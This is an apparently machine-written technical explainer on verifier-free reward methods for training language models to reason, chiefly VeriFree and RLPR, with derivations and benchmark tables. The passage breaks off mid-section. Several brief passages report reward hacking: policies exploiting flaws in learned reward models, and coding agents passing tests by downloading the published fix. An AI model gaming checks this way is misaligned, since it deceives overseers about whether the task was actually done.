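# Verifier-free rewards for general-domain reasoning: reference-answer likelihood, self-certainty and self-judgement

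## Training a model to reason when no program can check the answer

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. With language models, it has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a short program can compare the final number with a known answer or run the code against tests. Most questions have no such program, because a correct answer, such as an explanation in chemistry or law, can be worded in many ways. Developers usually have a second model grade these answers. Verifier-free rewards instead take the score from the model being trained, using either the probabilities it assigns or its own written judgements.

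### From token probabilities to an update

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws the next token from that distribution. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a *policy*, a rule for choosing the next token, and writes it $\pi_\theta$, with $\theta$ standing for the model's weights. Given a question $x$, the policy first writes a *reasoning trace* $z$ (its working, or chain of thought) and then a final answer $y$. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it:

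$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})$$

If the answer "8/5" takes three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is their product, 0.36. The product shrinks quickly as answers get longer (a hundred tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.00003), so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying them.

Now suppose something assigns the finished output a reward $R$. The policy gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights so that the average reward goes up. In the notation of Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, it is

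$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{z,y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

The bracketed gradients point toward weights that make this trace and answer more likely, and $R$ scales the update. The formula has no term for the quality of the trace's steps, so a trace gains probability when the answer that followed it scored well, even if the reasoning was bad and the answer was lucky.

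With rewards of 0 and 1 the raw formula only ever pushes up, and the estimate is very noisy. The usual remedy is a baseline: sample several outputs for the same question and reward each one for being better than its group. Two versions recur in this literature. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the mean reward of the *other* samples and stops there. Both call the result the advantage, $A_i$. For $G$ samples whose rewards have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the two versions are

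$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},\qquad A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

If the correct answer to a question is 8/5 and the policy's four attempts are "8/5", "1.6", "2" and "5/8", a competent checker gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO assigns advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, while RLOO assigns +0.67 to correct answers and −0.67 to wrong ones. (The full GRPO objective also limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and often adds a penalty for drifting away from a fixed earlier copy of the model.) When all four samples earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The training run behind *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's October report on its newest model family, therefore filters out groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails.

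### Verifiable rewards, and where matching breaks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, is this procedure with $R$ supplied by a *verifier*, which checks the generated answer against a *reference answer* $y^*$ that the training data provide for each question. The reward is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that made the method famous, learned to reason from rule-based rewards alone, one for accuracy and one for format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described the model in January 2025, and *Nature* published a version of the paper that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

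A rule of this kind is only as good as its test for a match. If a program scores the four answers above by comparing strings, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. GRPO then gives "8/5" an advantage of +1.73 and the other three −0.58 each, so the update pushes the policy away from "1.6", which equals 8/5, as hard as from "2".

Software for symbolic mathematics fixes that case, but it can't interpret ordinary language. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a chemistry example in which the reference answer is "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr" and the model answers in a full sentence that the partial pressure of ethanol is 30.0 torr and that of 1-propanol is 26.32 torr. The rule-based verifier marked this answer wrong. It also rejected 4.9 N·m where the reference was 4.9 J, which is the same quantity in other units.

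Looser rules can also give credit to wrong answers. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), which compared several reward sources across subjects, included a rule that gives partial credit by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two texts share divided by the number of distinct items in both together. If the items are words and the reference is "the drug lowers blood pressure", the false answer "the drug raises blood pressure" scores 0.67 because it shares four of six distinct words, while the correct paraphrase "hypertension eases in patients who take it" scores zero because it shares none.

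### What published pipelines use instead

Using a learned model for the comparison solves the wording problem but introduces a risk of *reward exploitation*, also called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the task better. A learned reward is an approximation, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that the policy can find its flaws. Programs have flaws too (Xiaomi's coding agents passed tests by downloading the published fix), but a program's criterion stays fixed and can be inspected.

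DeepSeek-R1's developers kept learned rewards out of the reasoning stages because they worried that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. No rule could check helpfulness or safety, so a last stage added reward models trained on preferences, after the model had learned to reason, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). DeepSeek had been less strict a month earlier. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a trained reward model that decides whether a free-form answer matches the reference and scores creative writing without a reference.

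Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) sets out the same division more clearly. Rules score the responses they can check. Where a reference answer exists but its wording varies, a large general model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, grades the response against it. Where no reference exists, a reward model trained on human preference data gives each response a single number. Scoring without a reference requires much more knowledge than scoring with one, because the reward model must have learned something about what makes an answer good, beyond how to compare two texts.

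Reports from 2026 still compare responses with a reference answer when one exists, but change the method when none does. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese developer StepFun, uses model-based verifiers for science and mathematics questions; over 450 training steps they beat a standard rule-based checker by 2.0% on average. For tasks without a verifiable answer, a *generative* reward model, which produces its verdict as text, compares each response with a fixed rival response. *GLM-5* (2026) uses judge models or other evaluation systems for mathematics, science and code, each returning a pass or fail. For general conversation it combines rules, scalar reward models and generative reward models. The report describes the rules as precise but narrow, the scalar models as efficient for training but prone to exploitation, and the generative models as more resistant to exploitation but noisier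 in their scores.

More and more, the judge works from a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for the task. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k,x,y)$$

where $s$ is the judge's score for criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. If naming the right drug counts 3, the dose 2 and a dangerous interaction 1, a response that gets the drug and the dose earns 5 of 6 points. Step 3.5 Flash grades research reports this way, with each criterion satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied. MiMo-V2.6 breaks professional tasks into yes-or-no items; code checks the deterministic ones, such as a value in a database, and a language model checks the rest. A rubric makes the score easier to inspect, but it does not remove the judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes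 the cost as a strong dependency on the quality of the verifier.

The judge has also changed. During MiMo-V2.6's training, the grader was the company's own model after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to predict example answers directly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had used a form of self-critique in 2025. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces scalar reward models for hard-to-verify tasks with the policy being trained, which grades outputs against a rubric. Reinforcement learning trains the policy's judging along with its answering, and DeepSeek still relies on a small, varied set of human annotations to guide the judging.

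Developers still use rules for some tasks. For security tasks in which the model must trigger a specific bug, Xiaomi checks the bug's type and location by string matching. It rejected a language-model judge because the judge gave different verdicts on the same input across runs.

### General-Reasoner's verifier, the usual baseline

Ma and colleagues built the trained verifier that researchers most often compare with verifier-free rewards. It receives a question, the reference answer and the short final answer extracted from the policy's output. It then writes a few lines of reasoning and ends with true or false, grading only the final answer and not the policy's reasoning trace.

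To build their data set, Ma and colleagues started from about 5 million web-crawled instructions, went back to the original pages for human-written answers, and used Google's Gemini models to pick out questions with short, checkable answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash then attempted each question eight times. They dropped questions it always missed as probably faulty and those it always solved as too easy, which left about 230,000 across mathematics, physics, chemistry, finance and other subjects. They trained the verifier on Gemini's attempts and its judgements of which ones were correct. The verifier has 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run throughout training. During reinforcement learning, an output with no extractable answer scores −0.5, and a verified answer scores 1, minus up to 0.5 if its length differs from that of the reference answer.

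On 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted as correct, the rule-based verifier agreed 22.2% of the time and the small trained verifier 78.7%. The trained verifier learned from Gemini's labels, so the test measures how well it reproduces Gemini's judgements. Because the sample contains only answers that Gemini accepted, the test measures how often a verifier wrongly rejects an answer. It doesn't measure how often a verifier accepts a wrong answer, which is the error that a policy can exploit.

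The effect on training was much smaller than the effect on agreement. Ma and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model for 120 steps with each verifier:

| Benchmark | Trained verifier | Rule-based verifier |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 60.1 | 58.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39.4 | 37.9 |
| SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| Mathematics average | 50.4 | 50.0 |

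On MMLU-Pro the rule-based run levelled off around step 60 while the other kept improving, so a longer run might have widened the gap. On GPQA, 1.5 points is three questions in the 198-question "diamond" subset. Rejecting nearly four in five correct answers lowers scores surprisingly little here. One plausible reason is that the group baseline needs the rule to accept only some correct answers, and the policy can learn to write in the form the rule accepts.

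An outside comparison is consistent with this. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B trained with rule-based rewards averaged 52.6 over seven benchmarks, against 52.0 for General-Reasoner on the same base. The comparison is not controlled, but General-Reasoner is evidently a respectable baseline and not an especially strong one, so narrowly beating it does not show that a new method beats the best available judge.

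### Taking the reward from the policy itself

Zhou and colleagues give three reasons for removing the verifier: it requires a strong model to begin with, the model being trained can exploit it, and it uses memory and computation. The first two reasons are stronger than the third, judging by Xiaomi's figures for training at scale. Grading accounted for 12.7% of the cost of reinforcement learning for the larger MiMo-V2.6 model, or roughly $330,000 of $2.6 million. That includes detailed comparisons of coding attempts, so dropping the judge on open-ended tasks alone would save less.

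The methods that drop the separate judge fall into three families, and what divides them is the information that each one needs.

*Likelihood rewards* need a reference answer, but they don't need a model to judge whether the policy's answer means the same thing. The policy writes a trace, the training program appends the reference answer, and the reward is the probability that the policy assigns to that answer. Zhou and colleagues' VeriFree and Yu and colleagues' RLPR both work this way. RLPR trains on 77,000 of the questions that Ma and colleagues collected.

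*Confidence rewards* use only the policy's own probabilities, so the questions don't need answers. The rewards are higher when the policy concentrates its probability on few continuations, whatever those continuations are.

In *self-judgement*, the policy or a copy of it writes a verdict on the policy's output, and that verdict becomes the reward. The amount of outside information this adds depends on what the judge is given. A prompt that only asks for a mark out of ten adds almost none, while DeepSeek-V4's rubrics and annotations add a fair amount.

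Whether a reward uses a reference answer matters more than whether it uses a judge. Suppose the policy has written two traces for the earlier question, whose answer is 8/5. After trace A it gives probability 0.9 to "2" and 0.05 to "8/5". After trace B it gives 0.3 to "2" and 0.5 to "8/5". A likelihood reward scores A at 0.05 and B at 0.5, so training favours B and makes the correct answer more likely. A confidence reward computed on the answer ranks A above B, because the policy's probability is more concentrated after A, so training makes the wrong answer even more likely. The mistake cannot be detected from the policy's own probabilities. Confidence rewards can therefore help only to the extent that the policy is already right more often when it is more confident. Self-judgement without a reference relies on the model recognising a bad answer more reliably than it avoids writing one. In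 this example it helps only if the policy, on rereading trace A, writes that "2" is wrong.

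## Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

VeriFree is the simplest of the likelihood rewards. Zhou and colleagues released it in May 2025 and published the final version at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. It works like RLVR until the policy has finished reasoning.

One training example runs like this:

1. The policy reads the question $x$, samples a reasoning trace $z$, and stops where its answer would begin.
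2. The training program appends the reference answer $y^*$.
3. The model processes the whole text in one forward pass, which gives the probability of each token of $y^*$ given everything before it.
4. The product of those probabilities is the reward, $R=\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$.

Scoring the reference answer adds little computation because the answer is already known, so a single pass through the model scores all of it. Generating text takes one pass per token, since each token depends on the ones before it. Zhou and colleagues also leave out the penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model, so they don't have to store that copy or a verifier.

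### Why the probability equals the average verdict

Suppose exactly one string counts as correct. Hold the trace fixed and average the verifier's 0-or-1 verdict over every answer $y$ the policy might write:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,z)}\big[\mathbb{1}\{y=y^*\}\big]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\,\mathbb{1}\{y=y^*\}=\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$$

Every term in the sum is zero except the one for $y^*$. If the policy would write "8/5" after a given trace 80% of the time, the verifier's average reward for that trace is 0.8, and VeriFree's reward is 0.8 without any sampling of answers. Averaging over traces as well gives the quantity that both methods maximise:

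$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

So VeriFree doesn't set the policy a new goal. It is RLVR with exact string matching, computed in a different way.

The weights $\theta$ affect $J$ twice, through the traces that the policy tends to write and through the probability of $y^*$ after each trace. The product rule therefore gives a gradient with two terms:

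$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big(\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)}_{\text{reasoning term}}+\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)}_{\text{answer term}}\big)\Big]$$

The reasoning term is an ordinary policy gradient: traces that make the reference answer probable become more likely. The answer term is supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer, except that the probability of the answer scales each update. Zhou and colleagues illustrate why the scaling matters with a trace that ends in a total of 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. Unscaled fine-tuning would train the policy to write "6" after reasoning its way to 7, which loosens the connection between its reasoning and its answers. In VeriFree the policy gives "6" a very low probability after such a trace, so the update hardly counts. (Two earlier methods based on log-probabilities,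 LaTRO and JEPO, give every answer update the same weight of 1.)

With $G$ traces per question, the update that Zhou and colleagues use is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z_i\mid x)+R_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z_i)\Big]$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of trace $i$ and $A_i$ its RLOO advantage. The baseline appears only in the reasoning term, and there is a reason for that. Subtracting a baseline from the reward of something the policy sampled leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the extra pushes cancel out over the policy's own samples. The policy did not sample the reference answer, so in the answer term nothing would cancel and the baseline would bias the update. In the reasoning term it is well worth having: without it, the 1.7-billion-parameter model finished more than 3 points lower on MMLU-Pro.

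### Two traces, with and without sampling noise

Suppose the policy writes two traces for a question, and gives the reference answer $y^*$ probability 0.8 after the strong trace and 0.1 after the weak one. VeriFree's rewards are then 0.8 and 0.1, and the RLOO advantages are +0.7 and −0.7. Repeating the calculation on the same traces gives the same values.

RLVR would instead sample one answer after each trace and give it 0 or 1. Four things can happen:

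| Verdicts (strong trace, weak trace) | Probability | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.72 | +1, −1 |
| 0, 0 | 0.18 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.08 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.02 | −1, +1 |

The strong trace's average advantage is 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.7, as before. But in 26% of cases the pair provides no training signal, and in 2% the update favours the weak trace. The standard deviation is 0.5, and reducing it to 0.05 by sampling alone would require a hundred answers after each trace.

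Zhou and colleagues prove the general version. Write $\hat G$ for the gradient estimate from a single sample. Averaging the verifier-based estimate over answers, with the trace fixed, gives exactly the VeriFree estimate, and the law of total variance then splits the noise into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat G_{\text{verifier}}\big)=\mathrm{Var}_z\big(\hat G_{\text{VeriFree}}\big)+\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\mid z}\big(\hat G_{\text{verifier}}\big)\Big]$$

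The last term can't be negative, so VeriFree's variance is never larger. Statisticians call this Rao-Blackwellisation, which means replacing a random draw with the average over that source of randomness when the average can be calculated exactly. In the example, if the policy writes the two traces equally often, the 0/1 reward has a variance of 0.2475. Differences between the traces account for 0.1225 of that, and sampling an answer accounts for the other 0.125, or about half, which VeriFree removes.

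How much sampling noise this reward removes in training depends on the traces. Sampling an answer that has probability $p$ adds variance of $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. When a trace ends by stating its result, the policy is nearly certain what to write next, so there is little noise to remove. Averaging over a large group of samples also removes much of the noise.

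An independent test suggests that the practical benefit is modest. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared the VeriFree reward with sampled 0/1 rewards, using RLOO with 32 traces per question. They trained two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters, one Llama and one Qwen, on two sets of mathematics problems. When the models answered greedily, always taking the most probable token, VeriFree scored higher in all four comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. When the models sampled their answers, VeriFree tied in the two Llama comparisons and scored about 2 points lower in the two Qwen comparisons. Training with either reward maximises success under sampling, so if lower variance reliably led to a better policy, the improvement should have appeared in the sampled results.

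### The join between trace and answer

Replacing the policy's answer with the reference answer can go wrong at the level of tokens. The policy is instructed to put its final answer between two tags, the first of which is `<answer>`, and the natural place to cut is just after that tag. But a tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, often merges neighbouring characters into one token. The tag's closing bracket may merge with the first character of the policy's answer but not with that of the reference answer, or the other way round. The spliced text can then contain a token sequence that the policy did not generate, although the gradient formula assumes that the policy generated the trace.

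Zhou and colleagues end the trace one character earlier, between the "r" of "answer" and the closing bracket. Standard vocabularies have no token in which an "r" is followed by a closing bracket, so a token boundary always falls there. Their program stops generation at the unfinished tag. A new special token would also have marked the boundary, but they expected it to hurt performance because such a token never appears in a base model's training text. When they cut at the complete tag instead, training the 1.7-billion-parameter model became unstable and its accuracy was lower.

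### When several strings are correct

The equality with RLVR rests on there being one correct string, and the pair 8/5 and 1.6 already breaks that assumption. Suppose the policy has written a sound trace and a trace with a slip in it, and then gives these probabilities to its possible answers:

| Trace | "8/5" | "1.6" | "2" | Chance of a correct answer | VeriFree reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
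| Sound | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| With a slip | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A verifier that accepts both forms would on average give the sound trace an advantage of +0.35, but VeriFree gives it −0.10. The update therefore makes the better reasoning less likely, because after the sound trace the model could still write the answer in either of two correct forms.

Replacing $\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$ with the sum of the probabilities of all correct strings restores the equality. This requires listing those strings, which is feasible when the answer is a fraction but infeasible when it is a sentence.

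According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, VeriFree trades the wrongful acceptances of a model verifier for the wrongful rejections of exact matching. The survey reports that even rule-based checkers, which are more forgiving than exact matching, recognise 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science.

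Some evidence suggests the trade is still a good one. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers randomly flipped the verdicts of code tests while holding the overall quality of the signal constant. The model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances, against 20.8 with clean verdicts. However, VeriFree's errors depend on wording rather than chance, and the policy can learn wording because the answer term trains it directly to write answers the way the data set does. If the data always used fractions, the probability on "1.6" would shrink over training and most of the problem would disappear, but web data follow no such convention.

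In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the mismatch remains after training. The question is which type of object astronomers measure distances to using the period-luminosity relation. The trained policy answered "Cepheid variables", and the reference answer is "cepheid variable stars". The policy's answer is correct, but its reward depends on the probability it gave to the reference wording.

To measure how much the assumption hurts performance, Zhou and colleagues built a data set with several accepted answers per question. They had an 8-billion-parameter model answer the roughly 12,000 problems from the MATH collection that it had already been trained on, and kept every form of the answer that a rule-based checker accepted. Then they trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model with VeriFree twice, once with the original single answers and once with the extended sets of answers. The extended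 sets slightly improved results on four mathematics benchmarks.

The assumption therefore does little harm in mathematics. This is expected, because answers in MATH are short and follow a house style, so most can plausibly be written in only a few ways. The ablation is weak evidence about chemistry or law, where a correct answer can take dozens of forms and where developers most want to do without a verifier. Later work still treats wording as a problem. Yu and colleagues found the likelihood of the whole answer too sensitive to synonyms and changed the formula in RLPR, and *DARL* (2026) aims to encourage diverse answers in verifier-free training.

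### VeriFree against a trained verifier

For their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, without prior supervised fine-tuning. They took questions from the set that Ma and colleagues assembled for General-Reasoner, kept only those with reference answers shorter than seven tokens, and used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to filter out poor ones, which left about 61,000. Each update used 16 questions with 8 traces each. The two smaller models trained for about 4,000 updates and the largest for about 3,000. That is roughly one pass through the data or less, so the policies can't have gained much by memorising reference answers.

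The comparison runs used the same models and data, but the reward came from Ma and colleagues' trained verifier. All figures below are percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

| Model and benchmark | Base model | Trained verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, MMLU-Pro | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| 4B, MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| 8B, MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| 1.7B, SuperGPQA | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
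| 4B, SuperGPQA | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| 8B, SuperGPQA | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

Both rewards improve the base model by 6 to 16 points, and their results never differ by more than 1.3 points. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so chance in the choice of questions could by itself shift the gap between two models by about half a point, and variation between training runs adds to that. VeriFree's lead with the 8-billion-parameter model may be real, but it is small. It is safer to conclude that removing the verifier did not lower scores on these two benchmarks.

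Some of the gain over the base models probably comes from learning the answer format rather than from better reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, whose questions have four options, the 1.7-billion-parameter base model scored 17.7%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to answer in a usable form. Any reward that teaches the format will raise such a score. Zhou and colleagues also tried a model descended from Llama, which started at 5.2% on MMLU-Pro because it followed instructions poorly. It reached 36.2% with VeriFree and 35.5% with the trained verifier. Comparing the two rewards is more informative than comparing either with the base model, since both trained models had the chance to learn the format.

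Results on smaller benchmarks are more mixed. On GPQA-Diamond, the 1.7-billion-parameter model did worse with VeriFree, at 30.3% against 36.4%, a gap of twelve questions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the result depends on the decoding settings. VeriFree led by more than 7 points with greedy decoding and a limit of 8,000 tokens, but trailed by 1 point when the limit rose to 32,000. The two policies were within a point of each other in all four settings where Zhou and colleagues averaged ten attempts per question. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 38.2% before training to 30.5% with VeriFree, while the run with the trained verifier scored 39.0%.

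VeriFree's largest leads over the trained verifier were in computer science and mathematics, which is also a little surprising for a method meant to reach beyond mathematics and code. In the 8-billion-parameter MMLU-Pro results, it scored 71.5 against 63.9 in computer science and 85.3 against 81.8 in mathematics. It led by 2 points in law and was slightly behind in health, psychology and engineering. Skills do carry over between subjects, though. A policy that Zhou and colleagues trained without any mathematics questions still improved on mathematics benchmarks.

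VeriFree was also ahead on MMLU-Pro through most of the 8-billion-parameter run, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the faster learning to lower variance. The experiment can't isolate that cause because the two runs were maximising different things. Unlike VeriFree, the trained verifier accepts paraphrases, and its reward includes penalties for a missing answer box and for answers of the wrong length. Zhou and colleagues made a cleaner comparison when they trained the 4-billion-parameter model on the MATH problems with either VeriFree or a rule-based checker. VeriFree scored 84.6 on MATH-500 and the checker 83.8. Of the other five benchmarks, two were exact ties and the checker was narrowly ahead on one. The derivation predicts this near-equality when almost every question has one standard form of answer.

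### The correlation between confidence and accuracy

Zhou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between the policy's average probability for the reference answer and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, and they conclude that this probability is a good proxy for reasoning ability. The data points are successive moments in one training run of the 8-billion-parameter model. Training raised the probability, since that is the reward, while accuracy also rose, and any two quantities that rise together over time will correlate strongly. The reward is a good guide to individual traces only if, for the same question, traces that give the reference answer more probability are better reasoned, and a correlation across training steps doesn't test that.

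In the same plot, the average probability stayed between roughly 0.15 and 0.40. By the equality derived above, that is also the rate at which the policy would reproduce the reference answer exactly, so even late in training it would have written something else more often than not. Some of those other answers were wrong, and some must have been correct but worded differently, like the one about Cepheid variables.

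### Short answers and multiple-choice tests

The six-token limit on answers helps VeriFree by keeping the product of token probabilities from becoming tiny and by removing many questions whose answers could be phrased in different ways. Ma and colleagues' example of two partial pressures, "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr", would not have passed the filter, because Qwen's tokeniser gives every digit a separate token and the two numbers alone take eight. VeriFree's main test therefore included few answers of the kind that rule-based checkers had failed on.

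Zhou and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model on Ma and colleagues' data without the length limit. It scored 63.2 on MMLU-Pro and 34.5 on SuperGPQA, against 62.8 and 32.5 for the General-Reasoner model of the same size. This shows that the method works with answers somewhat longer than six tokens. The result doesn't extend to explanations, because Ma and colleagues had selected questions with short, checkable answers.

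Multiple-choice tests hide the wording problem during evaluation. In training, the policy has to produce free text that matches a reference, but on MMLU-Pro it has to produce only a letter, and only one letter is correct. The policy can also reason by comparing the options. In one published example, a question about Kohlberg's stages of moral development, the trained policy goes through ten options one by one and picks the best fit, which it could not do if it had to write the answer unaided. A policy could therefore score well even if it had become worse at expressing correct answers in its own words or had learned to imitate the clipped style of web answer keys. Measuring these effects would take open-ended questions and a competent grader, so even a method that trains without a judge needs one for evaluation.

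Zhou and colleagues point out that VeriFree cannot score a programming task that has tests but no reference solution. When the reference is as long as a paragraph or a proof, its probability is so close to zero after every trace that the rewards barely differ. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried the same reward on long mathematical proofs, and neither of their models learned anything measurable.

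## Making the probability score stable and tolerant of wording

When the reward is the product of token probabilities, one unlikely token can have a very large effect on it. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the three tokens of a reference answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one reasoning trace, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The products differ fivefold (0.0063 and 0.0315), while the means are almost the same (0.537 and 0.550).

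Low first tokens like these often come from wording. If the policy would have written "hypertension eases" and the reference reads "blood pressure falls", then "blood" gets a low probability, but "pressure" gets a high one because "blood" is already there. An unexpected phrase costs the mean a term or two, while it brings the product close to zero. In RLPR, which they released in June 2025, Yu and colleagues therefore use the mean:

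$$r=\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|}\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,z,y^*_{<t})$$

This let them drop VeriFree's limit of six tokens per answer.

### What RLPR adds to the mean

Some answers are easy to guess from the question, so a high score doesn't always mean that the reasoning helped. RLPR computes a second score $r'$, the mean probability of the reference answer without any reasoning, and rewards the difference, clipped to lie between 0 and 1:

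$$\hat r=\min\big(1,\max(0,\;r-r')\big)$$

Subtracting $r'$ does not by itself change the GRPO update, because $r'$ is the same for every trace on a given question and GRPO already subtracts the group's mean. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) left a similar correction out of *NOVER* for this reason. Clipping the difference at zero does change the update. Suppose $r'$ is 0.5 and four traces score 0.9, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.2. Their rewards become 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0. The two traces that did worse than no reasoning now count as equally bad, and the trace at 0.6 moves from just above the group's average to just below it. If no trace scores above $r'$, every reward is zero and the question has no effect on training.

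RLPR also skips questions whose rewards vary little. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so eight rewards between 0.700 and 0.703 can produce advantages as large as eight rewards spread between 0 and 1. Most of what the policy learns from the narrow group is noise. The cut-off follows a running average of recent standard deviations because the typical spread shifts during training.

Unlike VeriFree's gradient, RLPR's has no term for the reference answer. RLPR updates the policy on the trace and answer it wrote, and treats the reward as a fixed number. That reward depends on the trace and the reference answer but not on the written answer, so the gradient from the written answer's tokens averages to zero and RLPR mostly trains the reasoning. It can still favour the reference's wording indirectly, because a trace that already states the answer in those words will score higher.

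### RLPR against rules, a trained verifier and VeriFree

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on non-mathematical questions from Ma and colleagues' collection. They tested it on seven benchmarks, including TheoremQA, which requires applying named theorems, and used language models to grade the free-form answers.

| Qwen2.5-7B | TheoremQA | Minerva | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.4 | 37.6 | 40.9 |
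| VeriFree, rerun by Yu and colleagues | 47.6 | 49.0 | 49.4 |
| General-Reasoner (trained verifier) | 52.1 | 51.7 | 52.0 |
| Rule-based reward | 52.2 | 54.9 | 52.6 |
| RLPR | 55.4 | 56.5 | 53.6 |
| RLPR without subtracting $r'$ | 52.7 | 54.1 | |
| RLPR without the filter | 52.5 | 55.1 | |
| RLPR with sequence likelihood instead of the mean | 33.5 | 34.2 | |

The comparison with the rule-based run is the best controlled, because both runs used the same data and nearly the same settings. RLPR scored only 1.0 point higher. Removing either the subtraction or the filter lowers its scores to about the rule-based level, so the lead depends on both.

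Replacing the mean has a much larger effect. With sequence likelihood, the policy finished below the untrained model on both benchmarks. This is not a fair verdict on VeriFree, which scored far higher in the rerun with its own short-answer data and its answer term. It does show that sequence likelihood is a poor substitute for the mean in RLPR, whose data include longer answers. (Yu and colleagues define the alternative as a geometric mean but discuss it as a plain product. A geometric mean would be milder, at 0.18 and 0.32 in the three-token example.)

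The gains carried over to other model families. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 42.3 with RLPR, 38.5 with rule-based training and 35.6 before training. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 averaged 26.0, 25.3 and 19.9 in the same order. RLPR's lead on Llama is the largest in the study, but the comparison is less even because Yu and colleagues left the usual filter out of the rule-based runs for these two families. They did so because the filter could discard more than 90% of the questions.

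They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three different prompt templates. RLPR reached similar scores with all of them, while VeriFree lost 8 points by step 400 with its own template, even though that template had worked better than the alternative in the 7-billion-parameter rerun. Reruns of a rival's method deserve some caution, and VeriFree had matched the trained verifier in Zhou and colleagues' own experiments.

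### Agreement with human labels

To test the reward separately from training, Yu and colleagues sampled eight responses per question from a publicly released model and had people mark each one correct or wrong. They kept 50 mathematical and 50 general questions that had both correct and wrong responses. They measured AUC, the chance that a correct response scores higher than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring would give 0.5.

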